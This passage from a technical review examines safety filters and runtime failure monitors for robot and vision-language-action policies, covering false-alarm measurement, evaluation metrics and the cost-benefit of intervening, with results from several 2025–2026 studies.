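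*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports similar behaviour in robot arms. In grasping and wiping tasks, the task controller followed a fixed plan, and the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without finishing the task. When two obstacles stood close together, the backup policy sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

In block stacking, most failures occurred because the filter moved the gripper into a pose from which it could no longer grasp the block correctly, and the controller could not recover. In a smaller share of runs, the backup policy moved the arm out of the camera's view, which made the filter less effective.

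A backup policy can keep the robot safe and still leave it unable to finish its task. Kim and colleagues require a backup policy to bring the robot into a chosen safe set within a fixed time, without a failure on the way, and to keep it there. They don't require that the task policy be able to continue from that set.

### Training the task policy through its filter

Another way to reduce stalling is to train the task policy with the filter's overrides active. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains and runs each policy with the same filter, so the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

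Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measured how much this matters. Their system first learns a safety value for each state and action, here with the sign reversed so that higher numbers mean more harm. A second network then learns to correct proposed actions by minimising

size of the correction² + λ · max{0, predicted harm + δ}

Here δ is a safety buffer, and λ sets the weight of safety relative to staying close to the proposed action. The filter can correct an action in one pass through this network, without searching through alternatives. If no action is safe, the same formula favours the one with the least predicted harm. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, but the robot executes the corrected actions, so the policy learns what happens after an override.

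Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect filter, the best policy trained under this arrangement earns as much reward as the best safe policy. A learned filter is not perfect, so they also tested variants of FAITH on Car-Circle, a simulated driving task, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Variant | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19.20 | 100% |
| Task policy trained through a finished filter | 18.46 | 100% |
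| Task policy not trained through the filter | 8.96 | 98.4% |
| Search over 1,025 actions instead of the correction network | 18.84 | 96.9% |

The return fell by more than half when the task policy did not train through the filter. In a simpler task with a moving point, it fell only from −220.6 to −230.5, so the benefit of training through the filter varies a lot between tasks. The second row shows that the filter and the policy do not have to learn at the same time. An engineer with a working filter could keep it and retrain only the task policy, although this may be impractical for a large policy that somebody else trained.

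The researchers also trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk without entering areas reserved for people. With FAITH, 99.95% of episodes were safe and the robot kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. With a simpler barrier filter, which treated the robot as a single moving point, the return at one setting was almost the same and 99.71% of episodes were safe. That is about 12 unsafe episodes in 4,096, compared with two for FAITH.

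In another test, each episode began with a push to the humanoid. When the push was strong, the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. FAITH kept 85.5% of these episodes safe, compared with 21.5% without a filter, but its return was lower because the robot fell more readily. Zhang and colleagues did not count a fall as a failure, but an owner who must repair the robot would pay much more for a false alarm that makes it fall than for one that makes it slow down.

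### Rewarding a filter for leaving actions alone

Another approach is to penalise the filter for being restrictive. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter on runs generated by a learned model. In each state, the filter sets a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, and the robot executes the allowed action closest to the proposed one. A number r between 0 and 1 measures how restrictive the boundary is, with values near 0 allowing almost every action and values near 1 forbidding almost every action.

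The filter earns 1 point for each step on which the robot is safe and the model is sufficiently certain of its prediction. If either condition fails, the filter loses 100 points and the run ends. Training then maximises

expected discounted points − c · r

The expected points lie between −100 and 100, and c is 0.1 in a cart-and-pole task and 1 in a simulated walking task. The penalty is therefore too small to outweigh a serious loss of safety. It mainly makes the filter choose the least restrictive of several boundaries that are about equally safe.

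Like UNISafe, this filter treats unfamiliar situations as failures. But the robot keeps collecting data near the edge of the familiar region, so that region grows and the filter can allow more actions. The task policy also trains with the filter active and loses reward in proportion to the size of each correction.

In both tasks, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods tested. That figure excludes the initial data collected without safety constraints, which amounted to four million steps in the walking task. When Eisele and colleagues removed the restrictiveness penalty, the filter became more cautious. In the cart-and-pole task, it still prevented failures, but the task policy performed worse. In the walking task, performance also fell, and failures increased.

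Training a task policy to avoid overrides can also hide false alarms. If the filter wrongly refuses every route through a narrow doorway, the policy may learn to take a longer way round. The intervention rate then falls because the robot avoids the doorway, even though the filter is no more accurate. Testing the filter on a fixed set of safe actions would still reveal the false alarms.

### Stopping safely while holding an object

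A robot may also have to abandon a task it has already begun. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, using OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA policy, in simulated LIBERO tasks. They prohibited one task at a time and trained the policy to stop doing it. Their method, SAFI, changes the policy instead of adding a filter.

They first checked that holding still was a suitable response. A scripted controller took over partway through each task and held the arm in place. They kept only the tasks in which this stopped the robot from completing the task and nothing fell. They then took recordings of the prohibited task and replaced the arm movements with commands to stay still. They kept the gripper command as it was at the start of each short sequence of actions, so a closed gripper stayed closed. They trained the policy on these new responses together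 with the original actions for the permitted tasks.

To test the retrained policy, the researchers let the original policy begin the prohibited task, then handed control to the retrained one either shortly after the gripper first closed or halfway between that point and the end of the task. They measured how often the robot still completed the prohibited task and how often it dropped an object or made one fall. They also measured how often it completed permitted tasks from the beginning.

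Of the methods compared, refusal training teaches the robot to return to its starting position. RMU disrupts the policy's internal representation of the prohibited task. Gradient difference trains the policy to make larger errors on that task while still imitating the permitted ones.

| Policy | Prohibited task completed after takeover | Drops and falls after takeover | Permitted tasks completed |
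|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Gradient difference | 11.7% | 27.5% | 40.4% |
| RMU | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| Refusal training | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

With SAFI, the robot almost always stopped and never dropped anything, with little loss of performance on the permitted tasks. The objects it was holding ended up an average of 3.1 cm from where they were at the takeover, compared with 27.6 cm after refusal training. The average completion rate was low, but SAFI was weaker on one task, placing a bowl on a plate, where the robot still finished 27.5% of the runs in which SAFI took over midway.

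In the tasks that involved putting an item in a basket, every drop by the original policy occurred in a run that ended with the item in the basket. The drop rate therefore includes some drops that were part of the task rather than accidents.

Tests that begin at the start of a task can miss failures in refusal training. A retrained policy never turned on a prohibited stove when it started from the beginning, but it turned the stove on in nearly every run when it took over partway through. In a bottle-placing task, it never finished after a midway takeover, but it dropped or knocked over something in 65% of runs. Measuring only task completion would have counted all of those bottle-placing runs as successful refusals.

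Training examples for the holding response had to cover the whole task. When Liu and colleagues taught the response only for moments before the gripper closed, the robot completed almost every prohibited task after a takeover. Spreading the same number of examples across the whole task reduced completions to 0.6%.

After a false alarm, a robot may be able to continue if it is still holding the bottle, but may not if it has dropped it. However, Liu and colleagues note that an unstable object, or contact already under way, may require a controlled movement, such as putting the object down or withdrawing the arm, rather than holding still. Holding still would also be wrong for the pan of wax over the hot plate.

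## Counting false alarms

A false alarm rate means little without its unit. Suppose a filter refuses one safe action in 1,000, which is a rate of 0.1% per step. If its errors on different steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe episode of 300 steps would be

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

If a safety filter wrongly refused 1% of safe actions, independently at each step, it would have a 95% chance of interrupting a safe 300-step episode at least once. To interrupt only 5% of such episodes, it could refuse no more than about one safe action in 5,850.

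False alarms are correlated, because a filter that wrongly refuses one action will often refuse the next few too. At a rate of 0.1% per step, a 300-step episode contains 0.3 false alarms on average, however they are spread. If they come in bursts of ten, there are 0.03 bursts per episode, so about 3% of episodes contain one. If the filter refuses either every step of an episode or none, only 0.1% of episodes are affected. A rate of 0.1% per step could therefore mean that the filter interrupts anywhere from 0.1% to 30% of safe episodes, and the actual share can only be found by counting interrupted episodes.

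Much of the evidence on whole runs comes from runtime monitors, which raise an alarm during a run but don't choose a safe action. Their designers usually count any uncompleted task as a failure, not only a collision or a spill. A false alarm is an alarm at any point in a run that would have succeeded. Researchers find out whether a run would have succeeded by letting the robot continue after the alarm or by applying the monitor to recorded runs.

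### When failures are rare

Suppose 1% of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful runs. It catches 9 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags about 49 of the 990 successes. The operator sees about 58 alarms, of which 9 are right.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here about 15%. In a test set where half of the 1,000 runs fail, the same monitor would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of 95%. Many test sets have a failure rate this high, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision on a robot that rarely fails. The monitor's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half its alarms to be correct when 1% of runs fail.

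### What the usual measures hide

Precision doesn't count missed failures. A monitor that raised one correct alarm and missed the other nine failures would have 100% precision. Accuracy is no better when failures are rare, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of the runs in the example correctly, compared with 95% for the monitor that catches nine failures.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving failures and successes equal weight:

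balanced accuracy = (share of failures detected + share of successes left alone) / 2

The silent monitor now scores 50% and the useful one 92.5%. But a monitor that detects 85% of failures with no false alarms also scores 92.5%. So does one that detects 99% of failures but has a false alarm rate of 14%, or about 139 false alarms in the 1,000 runs.

The AUROC, the ranking measure introduced earlier, is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures detected against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It doesn't depend on any one threshold, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all successful runs. When researchers score each run by its highest value, the AUROC also doesn't reflect how late in the run that value occurred.

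Detection time is when the first alarm comes, usually given as a fraction of the run. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run has a perfect detection time. Papers also treat missed failures differently. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out of the average, while *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) counts each one as an alarm at the end of the run. A monitor that catches only a few obvious failures early would look fast by the first method and slow by the second.

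### Building a score from successful and failed runs

SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict failure from a VLA policy's internal activations. It needs both failed and successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the good grasp gets the same label as the miss. The training method in *Hide-and-Seek* only requires that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one, and that scores be higher on average after their sharpest rise than before it.

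Liu and colleagues tried labels that rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run, which makes the labels for the early steps cleaner. With these labels, a SAFE network monitoring OpenVLA raised its alarms earlier, at 64% of the run on average instead of 93%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 80% to 69%.

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, needs no data from failed runs. It raises an alarm only when two signals are both high. The first is how unfamiliar the current image is, measured by random network distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs. Its copying error is large on images unlike those. The second is the entropy of the policy's actions. FIPER samples many action sequences for the same image and measures how widely they scatter over different movements. It uses entropy rather than variance because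 variance is also high when a policy has two clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

SAFE and FIPER both set their thresholds from successful runs, using conformal calibration. Liu and colleagues explain that SAFE's threshold aims to limit the chance of any alarm during a successful run. FIPER offers three thresholds. Two of them, a single constant and a band that varies over time, are set so that a chosen share of runs stays below them from start to finish. The third sets a separate limit at each step. It controls only the false alarm rate at each step, so a long run has many chances to cross it.

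### Agreement and delay

Römer and colleagues tested these thresholds on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and averaged the results over false alarm targets from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Detection time |
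|---|---|---|---|---|
| both signals are high | band for whole runs | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| both signals are high | constant for whole runs | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| both signals are high | separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| either signal is high | band for whole runs | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| either signal is high | constant for whole runs | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| either signal is high | separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

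Requiring two signals to agree before raising an alarm cuts false alarms because harmless oddities often affect only one signal. For example, the policy may have little uncertainty about how to move a block even when the block's size is unfamiliar. But the alarm has to wait for the slower signal, and a failure that raises only one signal never triggers it.

FIPER's headline balanced accuracy of 78% comes from the threshold in the third row, where the monitor flagged 35% of successful runs. The paper's bound on false alarms does not cover this threshold. At the two thresholds it does cover, the false alarm rates still exceeded their targets, probably because the test included successful runs with changed objects or starting positions, and the bound applies only to runs like those used for calibration.

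ReAP, by contrast, raises an alarm when either of its two scores is high. One network scores the current camera image. The other predicts how the proposed actions will change the scene and scores the predicted scene. Liu and colleagues set each threshold for a nominal false alarm rate of 15% and counted the alarms in 150 simulated runs of each of two VLA policies, OpenVLA and π0.

| Alarm from | OpenVLA: failures detected | OpenVLA: false alarms | π0: failures detected | π0: false alarms |
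|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 45 of 75 | 14 of 75 | 47 of 60 | 2 of 90 |
| Predicted result | 58 of 75 | 13 of 75 | 42 of 60 | 2 of 90 |
| Either | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |
| Both | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 |

If each score wrongly flags at most 15% of successful runs, the two together can wrongly flag at most 30%. OpenVLA's false alarm rate was close to that limit, at 28%, but π0's was 3% with the same nominal setting. The setting therefore doesn't reliably predict a policy's false alarm rate, which has to be measured on that policy.

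### Persistence

A monitor can also wait to raise an alarm until the score has stayed above the threshold for several steps. Suppose random noise pushes the score over the threshold on 5% of steps, independently. If one high step triggers an alarm, almost every 300-step run will contain a false alarm. If the monitor requires three high steps in a row, only about 3.5% of runs will. Real scores change more slowly than this noise, so the required period has to be longer than a typical harmless rise above the threshold, which delays every correct alarm by about as long.

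Römer and colleagues found that summing the scores over a short window produced far fewer false alarms than judging each step alone, and delayed alarms only slightly. Summing from the start of the run raised accuracy in some tests but delayed alarms much more. Such a total detects failed runs mostly because they last longer.

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) monitor how much of a VLA policy's visual attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the gripper and everything else. They compare this record with one from a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stop the robot if the two differ by more than a threshold for three seconds. To set the threshold, they find the lowest value that would let each successful run finish, then choose one that would let about 95% of those runs finish.

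They tested OGAM on ten simulated kitchen tasks with 130 reworded instructions per policy and a limit of 20 seconds per run.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped (false alarms) | Precision | Median stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 95% | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 72% | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 89% | 11.5 s |
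| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 69% | 5.0 s |

The precision column, calculated from the counts, shows the base-rate effect in real data. OGAM caught all 11 failures of π0.5, a newer version of π0, but almost a third of its stops were wrong because π0.5 failed so rarely. The counts are also too small to fix the true rates precisely. Catching 11 of 11 failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%, and five false alarms in 119 successful runs are compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly 10%.

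The median stop for π0.5 came at the earliest moment the rule allows, after two seconds for attention to settle and three seconds of persistence. A shorter wait might have caught those failures sooner. In most of the failures that OGAM missed, the policy attended to the right object but fumbled the grasp. In some of the false alarms, attention moved to the target about a second earlier than in the reference run.

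The 5% target is not guaranteed, because the typical pattern and the threshold come from the same successful runs. When Darwish and colleagues used separate runs for each, detection fell to between 76% and 100%. They have not yet tested OGAM on a real robot, and every simulated run of a task began with the objects in the same places.

### Alarms before and after things go wrong

An alarm 60% of the way through a run may come well before the robot's mistake or long after it. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model mark roughly where each failed run began to go wrong, then measured how far before that point each monitor raised its alarm. The results below are for OpenVLA on long LIBERO tasks, averaged over five threshold settings. The false alarm rates are calculated from the balanced accuracies and detection counts in the paper. A negative lead means the alarm came after the mistake.

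| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average lead, share of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8% |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | −49% |
| Random network distillation | 67% | 24% | −14% |
| SAFE, without memory | 49% | 12% | −5% |
| SAFE, with memory | 16% | 11% | +10% |

The lead is averaged over only the failures that a monitor detected, so the last row can show both the earliest warnings and the fewest detections. ReAP's early warnings came with the most false alarms. A monitor that flags 27% of successful runs will presumably also flag some failing runs by chance before anything has gone wrong, and the average counts those as early detections. ReAP's result for π0 is more convincing, because it detected 78% of failures with an average lead of 5% and a false alarm rate of only about 5%. Another monitor, Diff-DAgger, warned earlier on π0, with a lead of 12%, but it flagged about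 93% of successful runs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIPER, which requires alternative actions for each image. OpenVLA normally outputs only one, so Liu and colleagues had to generate the alternatives artificially. On π0, which produces varied actions by itself, FIPER's alarms were late by 18% of the run, compared with 49% on OpenVLA.

### Measuring progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use a simpler signal. They fit a linear formula that reads from π0.5's internal activations how much of the task remains, using successful demonstrations only. The monitor compares this reading with the amount that should remain at that time:

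score = predicted share remaining − (1 − elapsed time / average length of a successful run)

If the robot makes no progress, the predicted share stays at 1 and the score equals the elapsed time as a fraction of the average length. With a threshold of 0.3, the alarm comes only after 30% of the average time has passed. A slow run can also cause a false alarm. If a robot works steadily but takes one and a half times as long as average, a third of the task remains when the average run would have ended, so the score is 0.33, which is above the threshold.

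The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, and compared it with SAFE, which also learned from 300 failed runs. Each of the last three columns shows the share of failures each monitor had detected by that point, with the false alarm rate held at 5%.

| Monitor | AUROC | By half-way | By three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0.909 | 19% | 54% | 64% |
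| SAFE, without memory | 0.930 | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.923 | 37% | 59% | 72% |

The AUROCs differ by only about 0.02, but the share of failures detected by the halfway point ranges from 8% to 37%. The AUROC also depends on whether the probe classifies whole runs or single moments. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that it fell from 0.909 for runs to 0.788 for moments.

On a real Franka arm, the AUROC for single moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are hard to see and may barely change the policy's activations. But when they left the pouring task out of the probe's training, the AUROC for that task was 0.84, so 20 runs per task may be too few for a stable estimate.

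### Keeping the threshold in new conditions

A threshold set on familiar runs may cause many more false alarms once the scene changes. Lee and Har (2026) tested this in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their monitor makes four copies of a VLA policy, each with small random changes to some of its weights, and measures how much the actions of the copies and the original disagree. This resembles UNISafe's ensemble but needs no extra training.

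Applying the rank rule to the highest scores of 50 successful runs in familiar conditions gave a threshold with a false alarm rate of at most 5% on similar runs. The same threshold was then used on 12 sets of 500 simulated runs with moved objects, new surroundings or changed colours and sizes, where the 5% bound no longer holds. The average AUROC was 0.866 and the average balanced accuracy was 76%. One set with moved objects had the weakest results, with an AUROC of 0.640 and a balanced accuracy of 61%.

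Lee and Har report balanced accuracy but not the two rates it averages, so their results don't show how many false alarms the changes caused. In one set with altered objects, the policy succeeded in 489 of 500 runs and the monitor's balanced accuracy was 90.5%. A monitor could get that score by catching nine of the 11 failures with almost no false alarms, or by catching all 11 and wrongly flagging 93 successful runs.

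The ranking of the monitors also changed between simulation and reality. Random network distillation had an average AUROC of only 0.736 in simulation. For the real-world test, Lee and Har trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black one in 50 runs. Random network distillation did best in those runs, with an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for their own method. They suggest that anything unfamiliar is more likely to mean failure in a single, tightly controlled task.

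### Tests in which every override is a false alarm

Researchers can avoid having to judge what would have happened without an override by testing a filter where nothing can go wrong. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy did this with the empty bottle, which could not spill rice at any tilt. Li's master's thesis, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (autumn 2026), tested a filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid and used simulated walks without obstacles as a control group. The filter learns a safety value from camera images, laser distance readings or both, and counts any state within 1 m of an obstacle as a failure. In an empty room no state counts as a failure, so every override is a false alarm.

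Li reports that in this test the robot's path with each filter was similar to its path without one. This is encouraging but imprecise, because a filter could intervene at many steps, replacing the walking command with a nearly identical one, and hardly change the path. The thesis gives intervention rates of between 19% and 45% of steps for six versions of the filter, but these are averages over scenes of which about 10% had no obstacle, 45% had one and 45% had two. A separate rate for the empty scenes would have directly measured false alarms per step.

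In all ten layouts of Li's tests on the real robot, a bin stood close to the robot's straight path, and without a filter the robot hit it every time. Every run therefore needed an intervention, so the tests could measure misses but could not show whether a filter also intervenes in runs that don't need it.

As in the Skittles test, a few runs without a false alarm prove little. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 harmless runs without one, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. An empty room is also the easiest case. A filter with too large a buffer would pass this test and still block the robot from going through a doorway that is wide enough. A fuller test would add harmless walks close to obstacles.

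## Weighing false alarms against prevented failures

Every override in an empty room is a false alarm, but in ordinary use, once the filter has stopped the robot, nobody can see whether the run would have failed. A log with 500 overrides and no accidents is consistent with a filter that prevented 500 accidents or none. To count false alarms in ordinary use, engineers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without each override.

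### Finding out what would have happened

Developers of automatic emergency brakes face the same problem. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) counts a braking intervention as correct if the car would otherwise have collided. To decide that, it assumes the driver would have stayed on the same path at constant acceleration, as an inattentive driver might. If the driver was about to brake, a needless intervention counts as correct.

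For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what its self-driving cars would have done by themselves each time a human operator had taken over. The weak point of these "what if" simulations was that other road users, such as pedestrians, had reacted to the car's real path and might have reacted differently to the simulated one. A realistic simulation therefore sometimes had to model their behavior too.

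If a test runs entirely in a simulator, researchers can save the complete state when the alarm fires and continue from it twice, once with the intervention and once without. Each pair of runs has one of four results.

| | Succeeds with the intervention | Fails with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | rescue | failure either way |
| Would have succeeded | harmless false alarm | breakage |

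This kind of branching distinguishes false alarms that make a run fail from those that only delay it. The results are only as accurate as the simulator, which may model contact and damage incorrectly.

On a real robot, engineers can record runs with the filter off and apply the filter to the recordings afterwards. This gives the false alarm and miss rates but doesn't show what an intervention would have achieved. Replaying the recorded movements with the filter on, as Cao and Bansal did with the tomato throws, shows which failures the filter prevents but not how a policy would continue after an override.

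A third option is to withhold some interventions at random. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alarms and the engineers ignore 100 of them, chosen at random. If 70 of those 100 runs fail, about 70% of all the alarms are correct, give or take nine percentage points. If only 45% of the other 900 runs fail, intervening prevents a net 25 or so failures per 100 alarms. This method measures only the difference between the failures that intervening prevents and those it causes, because no run can be observed both with and without the intervention, but that difference is enough to decide whether to keep intervening. Withholding interventions is acceptable only where a failure is minor, such as a dropped sponge, and not where the robot might hit someone.

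### When an intervention pays

Let p be the chance that a run will fail if left alone, r the chance that the intervention rescues a failing run, and b the chance that it breaks a successful one. A failure costs L, and each intervention costs c in time or effort. Without the intervention, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the expected loss is

p · (1 − r) · L + (1 − p) · b · L + c

The intervention pays when this is the smaller of the two losses, which simplifies to

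p · r · L > (1 − p) · b · L + c

or, solved for p,

p > (b + c/L) / (r + b)

Suppose an intervention rescues 60% of runs that would otherwise fail, causes 10% of runs that would otherwise succeed to fail, and does no other harm. It is then worthwhile whenever the run has more than a 14% chance of failing. If each intervention also does one twentieth as much harm as a failure, the break-even point rises to 21%. The probability in this rule, p, is the chance of failure at the moment of the alarm. Averaged over many alarms, p equals the monitor's precision, which can be far above the robot's overall failure rate. To apply the rule to individual runs, the robot needs a calibrated risk estimate.

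The rule as it stands treats a broken run as no better than a failure, which is wrong if the failure is a collision and the broken run merely stops halfway. Let L be the cost of a safety failure and U the smaller cost of an unfinished task. If rescued runs still finish and broken ones end without damage, the condition becomes

p · r · L > (1 − p) · b · U + c

In the extreme case, the backup policy stops the robot permanently. This prevents every failure in which stopping is safe, but it leaves every interrupted task unfinished, even when the stop prevented a failure. Stopping is worthwhile when p·L > U + c, where p is the probability of a safety failure without the stop, L is the loss from that failure, U is the loss from an unfinished task, and c is any additional loss from the stop itself. If a collision is as bad as 100 unfinished tasks and c is zero, the robot should stop whenever the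 risk exceeds 1%. If a collision is only as bad as one unfinished task, a permanent stop is never worthwhile. If the override can itself cause a safety failure, for instance by making the arm drop a bottle, the inequality needs another term because the loss from that failure is L, not U.

An accurate monitor can do harm if its interventions break too many runs that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this with language-model agents. The critic predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but on a question-answering benchmark its best-performing intervention lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points and left another's unchanged.

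They recommend estimating p, r and b before deployment by running a pilot of 50 tasks with and without the intervention. In a simulated household benchmark, the pilot gave an r of about 12% and a b of about 56%, so the intervention would help only if more than 82% of tasks failed. About 89% failed, and the full test of 202 tasks showed a gain of 2.8 points. However, the agent succeeded in only about one task in nine, so the estimate of b is based on very few successes.

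### A navigating robot that clears its memory

*MOON* (2026) reports enough counts to check the rule in detail. It studies simulated robots that follow written directions through a building, using their recent camera images as a memory. After a wrong turn, this memory tends to keep the robot going straight when it should turn. A small network called the judge estimates whether the robot has left the route. When its score crosses a threshold, the system clears the memory and switches to a recovery policy trained to continue from that point.

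The first experiment tested the effect of clearing the robot's memory alone on four existing navigation policies, using paired runs from the same simulator state. Clearing raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% when the robot had just strayed more than 2 m from its route, but lowered it from 76.0% to 48.3% when the robot was on its route.

They then ran the full system with a different policy on two benchmarks, R2R-CE and RxR-CE. On R2R-CE, the judge raised an alarm in 527 of 1,839 episodes, and 375 of those would have failed without intervention, so p was 71.2%. The recovery policy completed 164 of the 375, but failed in 68 of the other 152, which would have succeeded without it. With c set to zero, the break-even value of p is 0.447 / (0.437 + 0.447), or 50.6%.

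| Benchmark and response | p | r | b | Break-even p | Net gain in completed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE, clear memory only | 71.2% | 29.1% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 33 of 1,839 |
| R2R-CE, clear and recover | 71.2% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 50.6% | 96 of 1,839 |
| RxR-CE, clear and recover | 75.6% | 53.8% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 220 of 3,669 |

The alarms were the same in the first two rows, but the better response nearly tripled the gain. The full system would have started to do harm only if the judge's precision had fallen by about 21 points, compared with eight points for clearing alone.

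In a control experiment, the researchers raised the same number of alarms at random, so only 36.6% fell on episodes that would have failed, which is below the break-even point. If r and b stay the same, the rule predicts that the success rate will fall from 63.8% to about 60.3% with the recovery policy and to about 57.8% with clearing alone. The measured rates were 60.4% and 58.2%.

The rule also helps choose the threshold, provided p describes only the extra alarms that a looser threshold adds, not all alarms. The researchers calibrated the R2R-CE threshold at four nominal false alarm rates. The extra alarms below are calculated from their published percentages.

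| Nominal false alarm rate | Extra alarms | Share of the extra alarms that were correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | – | 66.9% |
| 7.5% | 129 | 64% | 67.9% |
| 10% | 99 | 58% | 69.0% |
| 12.5% | 37 | 46% | 67.8% |

Success rose when more than 50.6% of the extra alarms were correct and fell when fewer were. The last drop, about 22 episodes, is too large to be explained by 37 extra alarms with that accuracy. A looser threshold also makes existing alarms come earlier, and part of the drop may be noise. The researchers chose the 10% level using the same episodes on which they report results, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, although cross-validation selected the same level in ten of eleven rounds.

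Setting c to zero is appropriate when a benchmark counts only whether the robot arrives, but not when someone has to carry the robot back to its starting point after every alarm.

### RESCUE: what an alarm is worth to a robot arm

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured the consequences of that kind of intervention. They ran two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on a suite of LIBERO tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions of those tasks. Of 1,562 episodes, 262 failed, all by reaching the 220-step limit. The researchers saved the state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. They then ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 of these checkpoints, with small random changes to the arm's movements. As a check, they replayed 3,000 checkpoints without altering the recorded conditions, and every replay reproduced the original movement exactly.

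The branches compared letting the policy continue with running a script that froze the arm, lowered and opened the gripper if its last command called for that, drew the arm back and then returned control to the policy. A checkpoint counted as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the chance of success from there was at least 50%.

On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 episodes. Of these, 14 had a checkpoint from which the policy could recover by continuing, and 33 had one from which it could recover by using the script. In 32 episodes, neither response worked from any checkpoint, so even a perfect alarm could not have prevented these failures. The script did not help π0.5, for which 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either response. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened with random movements, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50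 to 43 out of 51. The rescue chance r therefore can't be determined from the robot or monitor alone, because it also depends on the response and when it is used.

A third response, stop-and-reset, ends the run and starts the task again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated its value from the episode records without simulating it. A reset costs 1 unit, and time costs 0.1 units per successful run of median length. A failed run has to be reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted before the time limit. A false alarm costs a reset and another attempt. The highest affordable false alarm rate is then

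[p / (1 − p)] · d · s / k

Here p is the share of all runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, s is the saving from each correct alarm, and k is the loss from each false one.

One example is a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of runs failed. The monitor detected 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average, and each detection saved about 87 steps, or 0.09 units. Each false alarm lost about 1.24 units, nearly 14 times as much. To break even, the monitor could raise false alarms on at most 1.0% of successful runs, but it did so on 7.25%.

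In 1,000 runs, such a monitor would catch about 121 of 137 failures, saving time equivalent to about 11 resets. It would also interrupt about 63 runs that would have succeeded, losing time equivalent to about 78 resets. The net loss is 0.084 resets per completed task (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139). With π0.5, the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.45%, but its actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lose time overall if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT or 2.4% with π0.5.

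### Good detection scores, negative value

Most of the monitors in this test would have looked worth using by the usual measures. The researchers tested five types of monitor on up to four test sets each, 15 combinations in all, and scored each combination on five measures of detection and timing. In 61 of the 75 resulting comparisons, the monitor did clearly better than the measure's reference level. However, none of the 15 combinations had a clearly lower cost than never intervening.

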